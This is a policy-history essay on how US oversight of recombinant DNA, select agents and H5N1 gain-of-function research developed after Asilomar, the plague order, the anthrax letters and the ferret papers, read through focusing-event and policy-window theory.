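*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) argues that people at Asilomar had treated recombinant DNA as a question of research safety, which experts could manage inside the laboratory, and that Vellucci and his allies in Cambridge redefined it as a question of public health. Massachusetts cities had long had legal power to stop anything that might make their residents sick, so opponents could act with a majority on the city council and did not need a new statute.

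The council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by four months. Accounts differ on whether it covered all recombinant DNA work or only the P3 category. The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who later wrote a history of the controversy. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with some additional safeguards. In February the council overruled Vellucci and adopted the recommendation in an ordinance, with standards that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

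The ordinance was a binding law, so fears about recombinant DNA produced more than guidelines. It covered companies as well as universities. Although the council had the power to ban the research, it took most of its standards from the rules that the scientists had written.

Krimsky thought national developments soon overtook the local debate. Scheffler disagrees, and counts ninety communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024. He argues biotechnology companies came to value such rules because investors preferred a town with a settled policy to one that might suddenly object.

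### Why the federal bills failed

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, none of which became law. Kennedy's was the strictest of the main proposals. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article opposing the bill in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the health subcommittee, sponsored a bill that gave more weight to uniform national standards. In early 1978, he and Harley Staggers, the chairman of the full committee, prepared a milder version that would have applied the Guidelines' safety rules to everyone for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 civil penalty.

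The lack of an accident cannot explain why support for a law later declined, because nobody had come to harm in 1976 either, when that support was growing. It did mean that supporters had no victims to bring to a hearing and could point only to what might happen. The nearest thing to an accident came in 1982, too late to matter, when a technician at Biogen, a Cambridge company, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. City officials questioned the company's president, but no federal law followed.

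Scientists lowered their estimates of the risk during this period. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. They concluded that recombinant DNA was very unlikely to turn it into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Researchers had also bred strains too weak to live outside a test tube. In his article *Legislative the Laboratories*, written while Kennedy's bill was pending, Walter Sullivan noted the irony that some of the people who had first raised the alarm now thought the work could be perfectly safe and were trying to weaken the legislation. Kennedy put off action on the bill in September 1977.

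This evidence mainly concerned one kind of harm from one kind of bacterium, which politicians may not have realized. At a hearing in December 1977, critics challenged some of NIH's proposed relaxations so strongly that the agency had to hold more meetings with experts on viruses and plant diseases. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), Susan Wright traces the rise and fall of genetic engineering controls in the United States and Britain. She rejects the idea that policy simply followed the scientific facts, because considerable uncertainty remained. Official support for a law also continued after Falmouth. Fredrickson knew its findings when he endorsed the milder House bill the following winter.

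The third explanation is organized lobbying. Fredrickson says scientists were largely indifferent until February 1977, when NIH invited their leaders to read the penalties in the proposed bills. They and their professional societies then appealed strongly to Congress. Watson campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate. Biologists also succeeded in New York, where the governor vetoed a restrictive bill that the legislature had passed. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) credits their furious lobbying for the veto.

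But some of the most effective lobbyists wanted a federal law. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 report by Susan Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, explains that the university wanted uniform national rules that would override those of cities like Cambridge. When an amendment weakened the override in Rogers's original bill, Harvard withdrew its support. Kennedy defended local governments' right to set stricter rules, though the two sides mostly agreed on how scientists should handle bacteria.

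Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who helped with the milder bill, argues in his memorandum *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the 1977 bills stalled because their excessive administrative detail attracted so many amendments. Xconomy also mentions animosity between Staggers and Rogers, the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee. Animosity cannot be the whole explanation, since the two men sponsored the 1978 bill together. By June 1978 that bill had cleared committee, and Kennedy was rumored to be considering withdrawing his own.

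The Guidelines may have done the most to make a statute unnecessary. Zimmerman reports that nobody in Congress proposed safety standards other than NIH's. A law would therefore have added enforcement and coverage of private laboratories, but few new precautions. Those additions mattered in principle, but private companies were still doing only a small share of the research. In late 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to industry. Fredrickson, who had supported the House bill less than a year earlier, wrote that attempts at a statute "need not be revived soon".

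In the theory, a ready solution normally makes action more likely. Here it made some action very likely but further action less urgent. The Guidelines gave legislators a text to copy, but they also provided some oversight of research while the bills sat in committee. The new evidence, the lobbying and the Guidelines all reduced support for a law over the same two years, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Congress seems less likely to have let the matter drop if there had been no Guidelines.

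Scientists' resistance was apparently not limited to the United States. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the American and West German debates, reports that a planned gene technology law in West Germany also failed, in 1980, after research organizations opposed it. Britain, by contrast, came to regulate the work through its Health and Safety Executive, a workplace safety agency with statutory powers. Binding rules evidently did not require an accident if a government already had a suitable law.

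### Foresight or a narrow question

Many people regard this history as a model of responsible science. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, defends that view in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that laboratory infections and cancer-causing viruses were known hazards. Scientists spoke up before anybody was hurt, and he thinks the delay set the field back two or three years at most. Others were already having second thoughts by March 1977, when a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes his reply: "In that time and place it was the right thing to do."

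Critics reply that the scientists protected their freedom by deciding which questions to consider. Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that historians and sociologists have long described Asilomar as insular self-regulation. Science for the People made the same complaint at the time in an open letter to the conference, asking for the pause to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

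The organizers also excluded biological weapons from the discussion. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants worried about biological warfare, but feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. Kelle and Dando's *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern* (2026) concludes that leading scientists recognized the potential for misuse in principle but took no steps to prevent it. The exclusion shaped the rules, which ranked experiments by the danger of an accidental escape and so offered little protection against deliberate misuse.

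Commercial interests had a larger role than the conference program suggested. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the voluntary pause, and Berg knew about the effort. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) notes that researchers in San Francisco later broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. These events show why outsiders might not want the same community to judge both the hazard and compliance with the rules. Berg's concern about safety may still have been sincere, since he had postponed his own experiment three years before the patent application.

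The case that the scientists showed foresight is strong for accidents, which they set out to prevent, but much weaker for the issues they excluded. Good results in the laboratory do not show that about 150 invited specialists should have decided whether misuse or public consent belonged on the agenda. The scientists defined the problem and kept most of the decisions for themselves, which preserved something close to a policy monopoly. AI companies' own safety policies partly resemble this arrangement.

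### From relaxation to the 2026 draft

NIH needed to revise its rules within six months of publishing them, but it had not written a procedure for doing so. The revision took until January 1979. It exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and gave more responsibility to local committees. Califano also added more nonscientists to the advisory committee. NIH soon relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the oversight that remained.

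In 1980 and 1981 NIH considered proposals, backed by some organizers of Asilomar, to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee and kept the rules mandatory, partly to reassure the public. Breaking them had some consequences. After Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried an unauthorized gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980, NIH penalized his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years.

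The Guidelines thus outlasted the fear that led to them, much as Birkland expects of institutions created after a focusing event. They also came to cover new activities, including the review of gene therapy trials. NIH is taking comments on its proposed replacement until October 19, 2026, and the Guidelines remain in force during that period.

The draft would relax some rules further and tighten others. NIH would let individual committee members approve some low-risk experiments without a full meeting, and would stop covering most research on genetically modified plants. But institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that they don't have to publish now. They would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years.

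No particular accident appears to have prompted the draft. NIH's stated reasons are that the Guidelines are old and that research is becoming more global and multidisciplinary. NIH announced the review in September 2025, four months after President Trump's executive order on gain-of-function research, and then held six regional listening sessions. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 may have made officials more receptive to a broader biosafety policy, but NIH does not say so, and the timing alone is weak evidence. Kingdon's theory allows a policy window to open without a focusing event, and a change of administration and fifty-year-old rules could have opened this one.

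## The plague order and the anthrax letters: why terrorism led to statutes

The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978 were standalone bills, and none passed. In 1996, Congress passed its first statute on who could obtain dangerous pathogens, as one clause of a long antiterrorism bill. In October 2001, it used another antiterrorism bill to outlaw possessing pathogens without a good reason. Both antiterrorism bills gained momentum mainly from attacks that killed many people but did not involve pathogens.

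### Three vials of plague

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white separatist groups, faxed an order for three vials of plague bacteria to the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository that supplies microorganisms to laboratories. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The repository shipped the vials, but its staff became suspicious when he telephoned to complain about slow delivery. According to a speech by Senator Orrin Hatch in the Congressional Record (1996), investigators found nearly a dozen rifles, smoke grenades, blasting caps and white separatist literature in Harris's home, and the vials in the glove compartment of his car, still in their original packing.

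Nobody fell ill. The Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* reported that the bacteria were freeze-dried and therefore harmless until revived. An Ohio health official called the immediate threat to the public "probably minimal", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*.

Prosecutors struggled to find a crime to charge Harris with. Since 1990 federal law had banned possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. But the National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains that the government had to prove the owner did not have peaceful intentions, and Harris said he was researching a book. Ohio charged him with receiving stolen property. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, which they could do only because he had lied about the laboratory. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to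 one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. The order was useful to legislators more because it revealed this gap in the law than because of the danger it posed.

### The bill that Oklahoma City set in motion

Harris placed his order within weeks of two terrorist attacks. On March 20, 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. On April 19, a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Kelle and Dando say the two attacks greatly increased concern about terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, even though the Oklahoma City bomb was made of fertilizer and fuel.

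President Clinton had sent Congress a counterterrorism bill in February 1995, before either attack. The bombing made it urgent, and the Senate passed a version in June. The House did not pass its own until March 1996, partly because gun owners' groups and civil libertarians objected to the powers it gave federal agents. The delay helped the pathogen proposals, which were not ready when the Senate voted. The first of two government task forces on the subject did not finish its recommendations until July.

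The pathogen proposals then advanced quickly. On March 6, 1996, the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from CDC and the Justice Department about how easily people could obtain dangerous organisms. The next day, three House members introduced the *Biological Weapons Enhanced Penalties Act of 1996* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1996). Hatch introduced a fuller Senate bill on March 12. Six weeks later, on April 24, Clinton signed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which included Hatch's proposal as section 511.

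The coupling was easy partly because the same people controlled both bills. Hatch chaired the Judiciary Committee, and its senior Democrat, Joseph Biden, cosponsored the pathogen bill. Both were managing the antiterrorism bill, so they didn't have to persuade another committee to make room for the pathogen provisions. They also had little left to write, because the Justice Department had asked for the criminal provisions and CDC was already working with other agencies on rules for transfers.

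By April the antiterrorism bill was a conference report, a final text that negotiators from both chambers had settled and that members couldn't amend piece by piece. A senator who disliked section 511 would have had to oppose the whole bill two days before the first anniversary of the bombing. The debate was mostly about other subjects. According to the Congressional Record's *Terrorism Prevention Act* (1996), Senator Dianne Feinstein of California brought up Harris on April 16 but spent far longer on explosives, bomb-making instructions on the internet and death-row appeals, and when Biden moved to send the bill back to the negotiators, he wanted to add wiretap powers.

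Official histories of the resulting select agent program give different causes for it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* says that Congress passed section 511 because of Harris's order. The National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* (2010) presents the Act as a response to the Oklahoma City bombing. The two accounts are compatible, because the bombing led Congress to pass the Act and Harris's order led it to include a section on pathogens.

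Without the bombing, the government would probably still have regulated transfers. Hatch said that CDC already had wide authority over agents that threaten human health, and the agency had told his committee that it would propose rules in six months or more. The Act made CDC move faster. The agency proposed the rules on June 10 and issued the final version on October 24, according to CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996). But only Congress could create new crimes, and section 511 made it an offense to attempt, threaten or conspire to acquire a biological weapon.

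Hatch's bill had sponsors from both parties and might eventually have passed on its own, though the history of the next proposal gives some reason to doubt it.

### Five years without a ban on possession

The 1996 Act did not fully address the problem of people like Harris, although Feinstein told the Senate that the bill "clearly takes care of that problem". The new rules covered only transfers, requiring laboratories that sent or received select agents to register. According to Dagen's law review article *Bioterrorism* (2000), possession remained legal unless a prosecutor could prove that the owner intended to use the agent as a weapon. The Act also omitted the House bill's ban on trying to acquire agents under false pretenses, which would have described Harris's conduct better than anything Congress enacted.

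Officials knew about this gap, and FBI cases involving biological agents were rising. According to testimony that Dagen cites, the FBI opened 22 such cases in 1997, 112 in 1998 and 100 in the first five months of 1999. Many were hoaxes, so the figures are a better measure of alarm than of danger.

Harris was at the center of another potential focusing event in February 1998, when federal agents arrested him and another man in Nevada on suspicion of possessing anthrax. The material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. Prosecutors dropped the federal charges the following week, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped*, but Harris was still accused of violating his probation.

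Proposals were also developing in the policy stream. By 1999 the Justice Department had nearly finished a bill to punish unauthorized possession, unsafe handling and hoaxes. In May of that year a U.S. House subcommittee held a hearing on whether existing law was adequate. Kellman, a law professor who developed many of his ideas for the National Commission on Terrorism, proposed licensing the possession of pathogens (Kellman 2001).

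The American Society for Microbiology worried that the law would restrict research too much. Its representative told Congress that infectious diseases killed about 17 million people a year worldwide and that researchers needed dangerous organisms to study these diseases. The representative also warned that extreme limits on exchanging cultures might drive scientists out of the field. The Justice Department worked with the Department of Health and Human Services to protect legitimate research in its draft, so the disagreement was more about the details of the law than about whether to have one.

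Congress passed no ban on possession, even though the proposal had official support, a worsening indicator and a well-known villain. There had been no disaster to prompt a ban, and Congress had no urgent bill to add it to.

### The anthrax letters and two new laws

After hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, Congress began work on what became the USA PATRIOT Act. On October 4, officials announced that a man in Florida had inhalational anthrax, and he died the next day. Somebody had mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them, and decontaminating offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Daschle's staff opened the letter to him on October 15, while the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the PATRIOT Act.

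The three statutes added different powers:

| Statute | Date signed | Main additions on pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, section 511 | April 24, 1996, a year after Oklahoma City | Crimes of attempt, threat and conspiracy; a list of select agents; rules on transfers |
| USA PATRIOT Act | October 26, 2001, 45 days after September 11 and 22 days after the first anthrax announcement | Crime of possession without a peaceful justification; ban on possession by some groups, such as people with serious criminal records |
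| Bioterrorism Act | June 12, 2002, about eight months after the first anthrax announcement | Registration of those who possess or use select agents; security checks on individuals; further penalties |

The PATRIOT Act made it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent "of a type or in a quantity" that the circumstances do not justify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons*. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that someone keeping plague in a glove compartment planned to use it. They could instead show that the person had no good reason to have it. The U.S. Code sets a maximum sentence of ten years.

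The Justice Department had been working on such an offense since at least 1999, which helps explain how Congress could enact one in less than seven weeks. Congress started writing the bill before anybody knew about the anthrax, so the letters were not the reason it existed. The letters probably made the pathogen provisions harder to remove or weaken, but September 11 might have been enough to get those provisions passed.

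The letters had a clearer effect on the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act (the Bioterrorism Act), though it too built on earlier complaints. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats cited a commission led by Governor Jim Gilmore of Virginia, which had found that the government had too little control over existing stocks of pathogens. The Democrats complained that CDC did not fully know who possessed select agents, because the 1996 rules covered only transfers. Feinstein was again among those pressing the issue, and on November 6, 2001, she chaired the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Germs, Toxins and Terror* (2001).

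This statute shows that a pathogen law didn't always have to be attached to an unrelated bill. It was a bioterrorism bill from the start, and it passed the House by 425 to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. Congress even attached another measure to it, a renewal of the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, which were due to expire in 2002. A pathogen attack that reached the Senate's own offices was evidently enough to get a pathogen bill passed on its own. The plague order had not done that, at least not within a year.

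### Why a criminal culprit helps

In 1995 and 2001, legislators could blame someone who seemed to be an outsider to science. Harris claimed to be a microbiologist, but the press described him as a white supremacist. The anthrax letters contained slogans that suggested Islamist extremists had sent them. Nobody had to decide whether ordinary laboratory practice was too dangerous, which had been the central and very technical question in the recombinant DNA debate.

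When an incident involves a criminal, Congress can also respond by creating offenses and raising sentences, which it does routinely and can do without setting up a new agency or judging which experiments are worth the risk. Section 511 mostly extended an existing criminal statute and set deadlines for an existing department to write rules, whereas Kennedy's 1977 bill had called for a new licensing commission.

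Scientists had little reason to oppose laws against terrorists, especially since the drafters protected research. Hatch's bill called for the "appropriate availability" of agents for research and education, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the weapons offense exempts "bona fide research". In 1977 Harvard and other universities had lobbied over rules that would apply mainly to their own staff, but fighting the 1996 bill would have made a university seem to be defending Harris's right to buy plague.

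The laws of 2001 and 2002 placed burdens on scientists, and many were unhappy about them. Brickley's *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists* reported their unease soon after the Bioterrorism Act passed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described the case of Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who had saved anthrax samples when he should have destroyed them. He faced prison and large fines under a law that Congress had written with terrorists in mind. Criminals prompted the rules, but most of the people who have to follow them are researchers, technicians and administrators. Universities and other academic institutions accounted for 36 percent of the 230 organizations in the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024, the largest share of any group.

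Under these laws, scientists and their funders still made most decisions about which experiments to do and what to publish. A National Academies committee addressed those decisions in the Fink report of 2004.

Fear might also have produced the statutes, whoever was responsible for the attacks of 1995 and 2001. The attacks killed many people, and one of the anthrax letters reached the Senate majority leader. The later history of the anthrax case helps to separate the effect of fear from the effect of who was blamed, because the FBI eventually blamed a very different person for the same five deaths.

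### When the suspect was a government scientist

On August 6, 2008, the Justice Department announced that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters and had acted alone. He had killed himself the week before, so the case never went to trial. Some of his colleagues did not believe he was guilty. In 2011 a National Academies panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

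If the FBI was right about Ivins, the new laws were mostly designed to stop a different kind of person. Ivins worked with anthrax legally as part of his job, so a ban on unjustified possession would have done little to keep it from him, though it would have given prosecutors another charge if he misused it. Preventing an attack by an insider requires measures such as psychological screening, closer supervision and limits on working alone. These affect every scientist with access, so scientists have far more reason to resist them than to resist a law against buying plague under a false name.

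The main responses came from the executive branch. In January 2009 President Bush ordered a working group to review laboratory security. In July 2010, almost two years after the FBI named Ivins, President Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which directed agencies to identify the most dangerous select agents, now called Tier 1, and to consider shortening the rest of the list. The order also called for stronger physical security and better checks on the reliability of staff who handled Tier 1 agents. It created a panel of federal experts to advise on these changes. CDC and the Department of Agriculture put the main requirements into regulations in October 2012.

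Members of Congress did try to legislate. Senators Richard Burr and Edward Kennedy introduced the Select Agent Program and Biosafety Improvement Act in June 2008, before the FBI named Ivins, and it was reintroduced in 2009. The bill would have renewed the program and ordered an outside review of it. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a stronger bill in 2009, the WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act, which would have given the Department of Homeland Security a role in setting security standards for laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens. Their committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it.

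Several obstacles probably contributed. Microbiologists did not want a second regulator, and the Lieberman–Collins bill involved the jurisdiction of more than one committee. The administration was preparing its own reforms, and Congress was occupied with the financial crisis and health insurance. The sponsors also had no antiterrorism bill as urgent as those of 1996 and 2001 to attach their proposals to. It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most.

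The outcome fits the idea that a statute is easier to pass when the criminal is an outsider, but the comparison is imperfect. By 2008, seven years had passed since the deaths, and public fear had subsided. More importantly, Congress had already given the agencies broad powers in 2002, so the president could tighten security without a new law. The NIH Guidelines had similarly made a statute seem less necessary in the 1970s.

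## The H5N1 ferret papers: a publication as the trigger

The laws of 2001 and 2002 followed attacks that killed people, but the next major change in American oversight followed two unpublished manuscripts about bird flu. The experiments they described had made nobody ill, but they suggested that a very deadly virus could become contagious among humans, and many people feared that publishing the details would help somebody create such a virus.

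H5N1 is a type of bird flu that has devastated poultry farming in many countries. It rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases may go undiagnosed.

Two NIH-funded research groups separately studied whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a rough guide to how a virus will behave in humans. The results suggested that natural H5N1 might gain the same ability, but they could not show how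 likely that was or whether either laboratory virus would spread among people.

### From a conference talk to a federal policy

Fouchier announced his result on September 12, 2011, to hundreds of flu specialists at a conference in Malta. According to Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, one researcher there compared preparing for such a virus to preparing against terrorism, but terrorism was not discussed further. Two science magazines reported the announcement that month. In October the US government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts, which had by then been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*.

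Wider attention came in late November, when the news site of *Science* published an interview in which Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". On December 20, NIH announced that the NSABB had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never before recommended withholding part of a paper.

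*Science versus Spin* (2012), an essay by a risk communication specialist, says that neither the NSABB nor the government could enforce this advice. The journals held the papers back anyway. Tu points out in *Between Publishing and Perishing* that NIH houses the board and also funds much of the life sciences, so researchers and journals had little leverage to refuse.

On January 20, 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on any work with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NSABB's members compared the moment to Asilomar. However, the Berg letter had asked scientists to put off experiments whose results nobody yet knew, while the flu researchers stopped after they had the results that caused the alarm.

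The World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 people in Geneva on February 16 and 17, including some who had worked on the studies. According to the meeting report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the group preferred full publication and thought the pause should continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work.

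On March 29 the US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research of concern. The next day the NSABB reversed its advice and supported publication, and on April 20 the government agreed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22. The research pause, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year. In early 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments of this kind to fund.

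### Why the NSABB changed its mind

In December the board unanimously wanted to withhold details from both papers, but in March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, after he had made some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought the viruses in the revised papers did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm soon. New evidence also suggested that the details could help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Some members feared that if the United States withheld useful information, other countries would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

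The minority thought Fouchier's revised paper could enable misuse in the near term, because his viruses appeared as harmful as the natural strain they came from. They also doubted its benefit, because surveillance systems of the time could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, and natural viruses might evolve along a different path from the laboratory ones.

The two sides had read the same manuscript and disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier's public statements had not helped. *New Scientist* reported in September 2011 that his virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and ABC News published a similar account in January. *Science versus Spin* found no sign that Fouchier or his employer corrected either report at the time. Then, at a panel discussion on February 29, he disputed that the virus killed ferrets in this way or spread as easily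 as seasonal flu. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen 2012) reported that Fouchier and a leading US health official were now offering "new data" on the risk. *Science versus Spin* infers that he first wanted to arouse interest and later to calm people down, but acknowledges that this is a guess about his motives.

Lower estimates of danger had helped to stop the recombinant DNA bills in the 1970s, but they did not stop the 2012 policy, which the government issued on the first day of the board's two-day meeting. The board wrote that the policy had informed its discussion. The policy may have made it easier for members to approve the papers, since they could now expect agencies to catch the next case earlier.

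### A solution that had waited since 2004

The government issued the policy 100 days after NIH announced the board's objection. It could act so quickly because others had done most of the thinking years before.

In 2002 the National Academies convened a committee, chaired by Gerald Fink, on how to keep terrorists from using biotechnology without holding back research. Its 2004 report, the Fink report, relied mainly on voluntary self-governance by scientists. Local committees that already reviewed recombinant DNA work would also consider whether it could be misused, and journals would consider security before publishing. The report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review: those that would defeat vaccines, confer drug resistance, make a pathogen more virulent or more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it evade detection, or help turn it into a weapon.

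The committee also asked HHS to create an advisory board, which became the NSABB and first met in 2005. In 2007 the board proposed a framework for reviewing dual-use research, in which a project's lead scientist would make the first assessment and the institution would review the risky cases under federal guidelines. Kelle and Dando note that the first of the framework's 12 guiding principles made "unfettered progress and communication of science" the default.

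The government did not turn the framework into a general policy for almost five years. Akst's *Risky Research Review* reports that NIH and CDC reviewed the research done in their own laboratories, but no rule required every agency to review the work it paid for elsewhere. When the NSABB's members explained their December advice in *Science*, they complained that earlier efforts to define dangerous research had lacked concrete examples, and wrote that they were "now confronted by a potent, real-world example."

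This is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's coupling. The members had a proposal but no convincing problem until the manuscripts provided one. But they were unusual policy entrepreneurs, because the government had appointed them to look for this kind of problem.

The 2012 policy took its definition of dual-use research of concern from the board, with small changes. It required agencies to review all research they conducted or funded on any of 15 pathogens and toxins that might have one of seven effects. Most of those effects match the experiments listed in the Fink report. Agencies had 60 days to count the projects the policy covered and 90 days to report how many were of concern. For a risky project, they could ask for a safer design or tighter security. If that was not enough, they could ask the authors to leave details out of a publication, classify the research, or stop funding it.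 Under the policy, the funding agency made the first assessment, which the 2007 framework had left to the scientist.

The ferret papers more likely determined when officials finished the policy than prompted them to start it. NIH said in its December 20 statement that the government was already developing one.

The 2013 HHS framework was narrower but more demanding. It set seven conditions that an H5N1 experiment of this type had to meet before HHS would fund it. These included requirements that no safer method could answer the same question and that the laboratory could manage the risks of accident and misuse. The virus also had to be one that could evolve naturally. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity policy specialist quoted by Kelle and Dando, considers this condition the most important. If a virus would almost certainly never evolve naturally, making it adds a danger while preparing the world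 for an outbreak that would not otherwise happen.

Officials agreed on the outline at a two-day meeting in December 2012. Zielinska reported in *The End of Days for H5N1 Moratorium?* that gain-of-function experiments took up only about 1 percent of the influenza budget at NIH's infectious disease institute. The institute's director, Anthony Fauci, expected researchers without NIH money to resume before the new rules took effect.

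### Three earlier papers that opened no window

Scientists had published alarming results before. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse plagues unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could do the same with smallpox. In 2002 another group built poliovirus from laboratory chemicals, and journalists suggested that terrorists now had a recipe for any virus. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

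The difference in outcome probably depended a lot on who objected and when. The mousepox paper was already in print, with its methods, when people began to worry about it. In the Fink report, the committee later defended publication because it thought specialists could have predicted the result and needed the warning. It was also not very worried about the poliovirus synthesis, because scientists had known since 1981 that this was possible, and the method was laborious. The NSABB did review the 1918 paper, but unanimously recommended publishing it in full.

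Of the four cases, only H5N1 had an official body advise against full publication while the journals could still act on the advice. The journals then had to decide whether to follow it, and reporters had a dispute to cover, so the advice may have done as much to focus attention as the experiments did. However, the interview in which Fouchier described his virus came four weeks before the advice was announced, so the story was already growing.

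With only four cases, other differences could also explain the result. H5N1 was still infecting people, and more than half of the confirmed patients had died. In 2001 and 2002, the anthrax letters had drawn attention to terrorists' access to pathogens, and Congress was already writing laws about that. The policy stream had also changed since the 1918 paper, which appeared when the NSABB had only just begun to meet and its framework was two years away.

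None of the earlier papers led to a rule of its own, but they added to the ideas that officials later used. The first two gave the Fink committee cases to discuss, and the 2012 policy lists the reconstructed 1918 virus among its 15 agents.

### A weak fit with Birkland's definition

The ferret papers meet Birkland's definition only in part. The announcement came on a particular date, but the research behind it did not happen suddenly. Fouchier and colleagues write that their department had discussed such work since 1997 and applied for American funding after a 2005 call for proposals. The Dutch government gave them an explicit permit in 2007. Officials in two countries had years to object before people outside the field found out in late 2011.

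The event was rare, but it counts as harmful only because it revealed a possible future harm. Participants in the WHO meeting reported no safety breach at either laboratory, so the papers did not describe even a near-miss. A flu pandemic would also threaten almost everyone, so no particular group had more reason than others to organize. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, environmental groups could point to damage in one place.

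The case is weakest on the criterion that policymakers and the public learn of the event at the same time. Flu specialists heard about the research in September, the government asked for a review in October, and most of the public learned of it in November or later. Birkland's theory suggests that the organizations involved will use such a delay to prepare a reassuring explanation, but in late November Erasmus Medical Center said on its website that the virus "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although nobody had tested this. Fouchier did not begin to emphasize how limited the danger was until 2012.

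A potential focusing event this weak might not have changed policy if the response had required a vote in Congress. The executive branch already had a draft policy, a board that wanted action, and the money to enforce its decision.

### Letters from Congress and a Dutch export license

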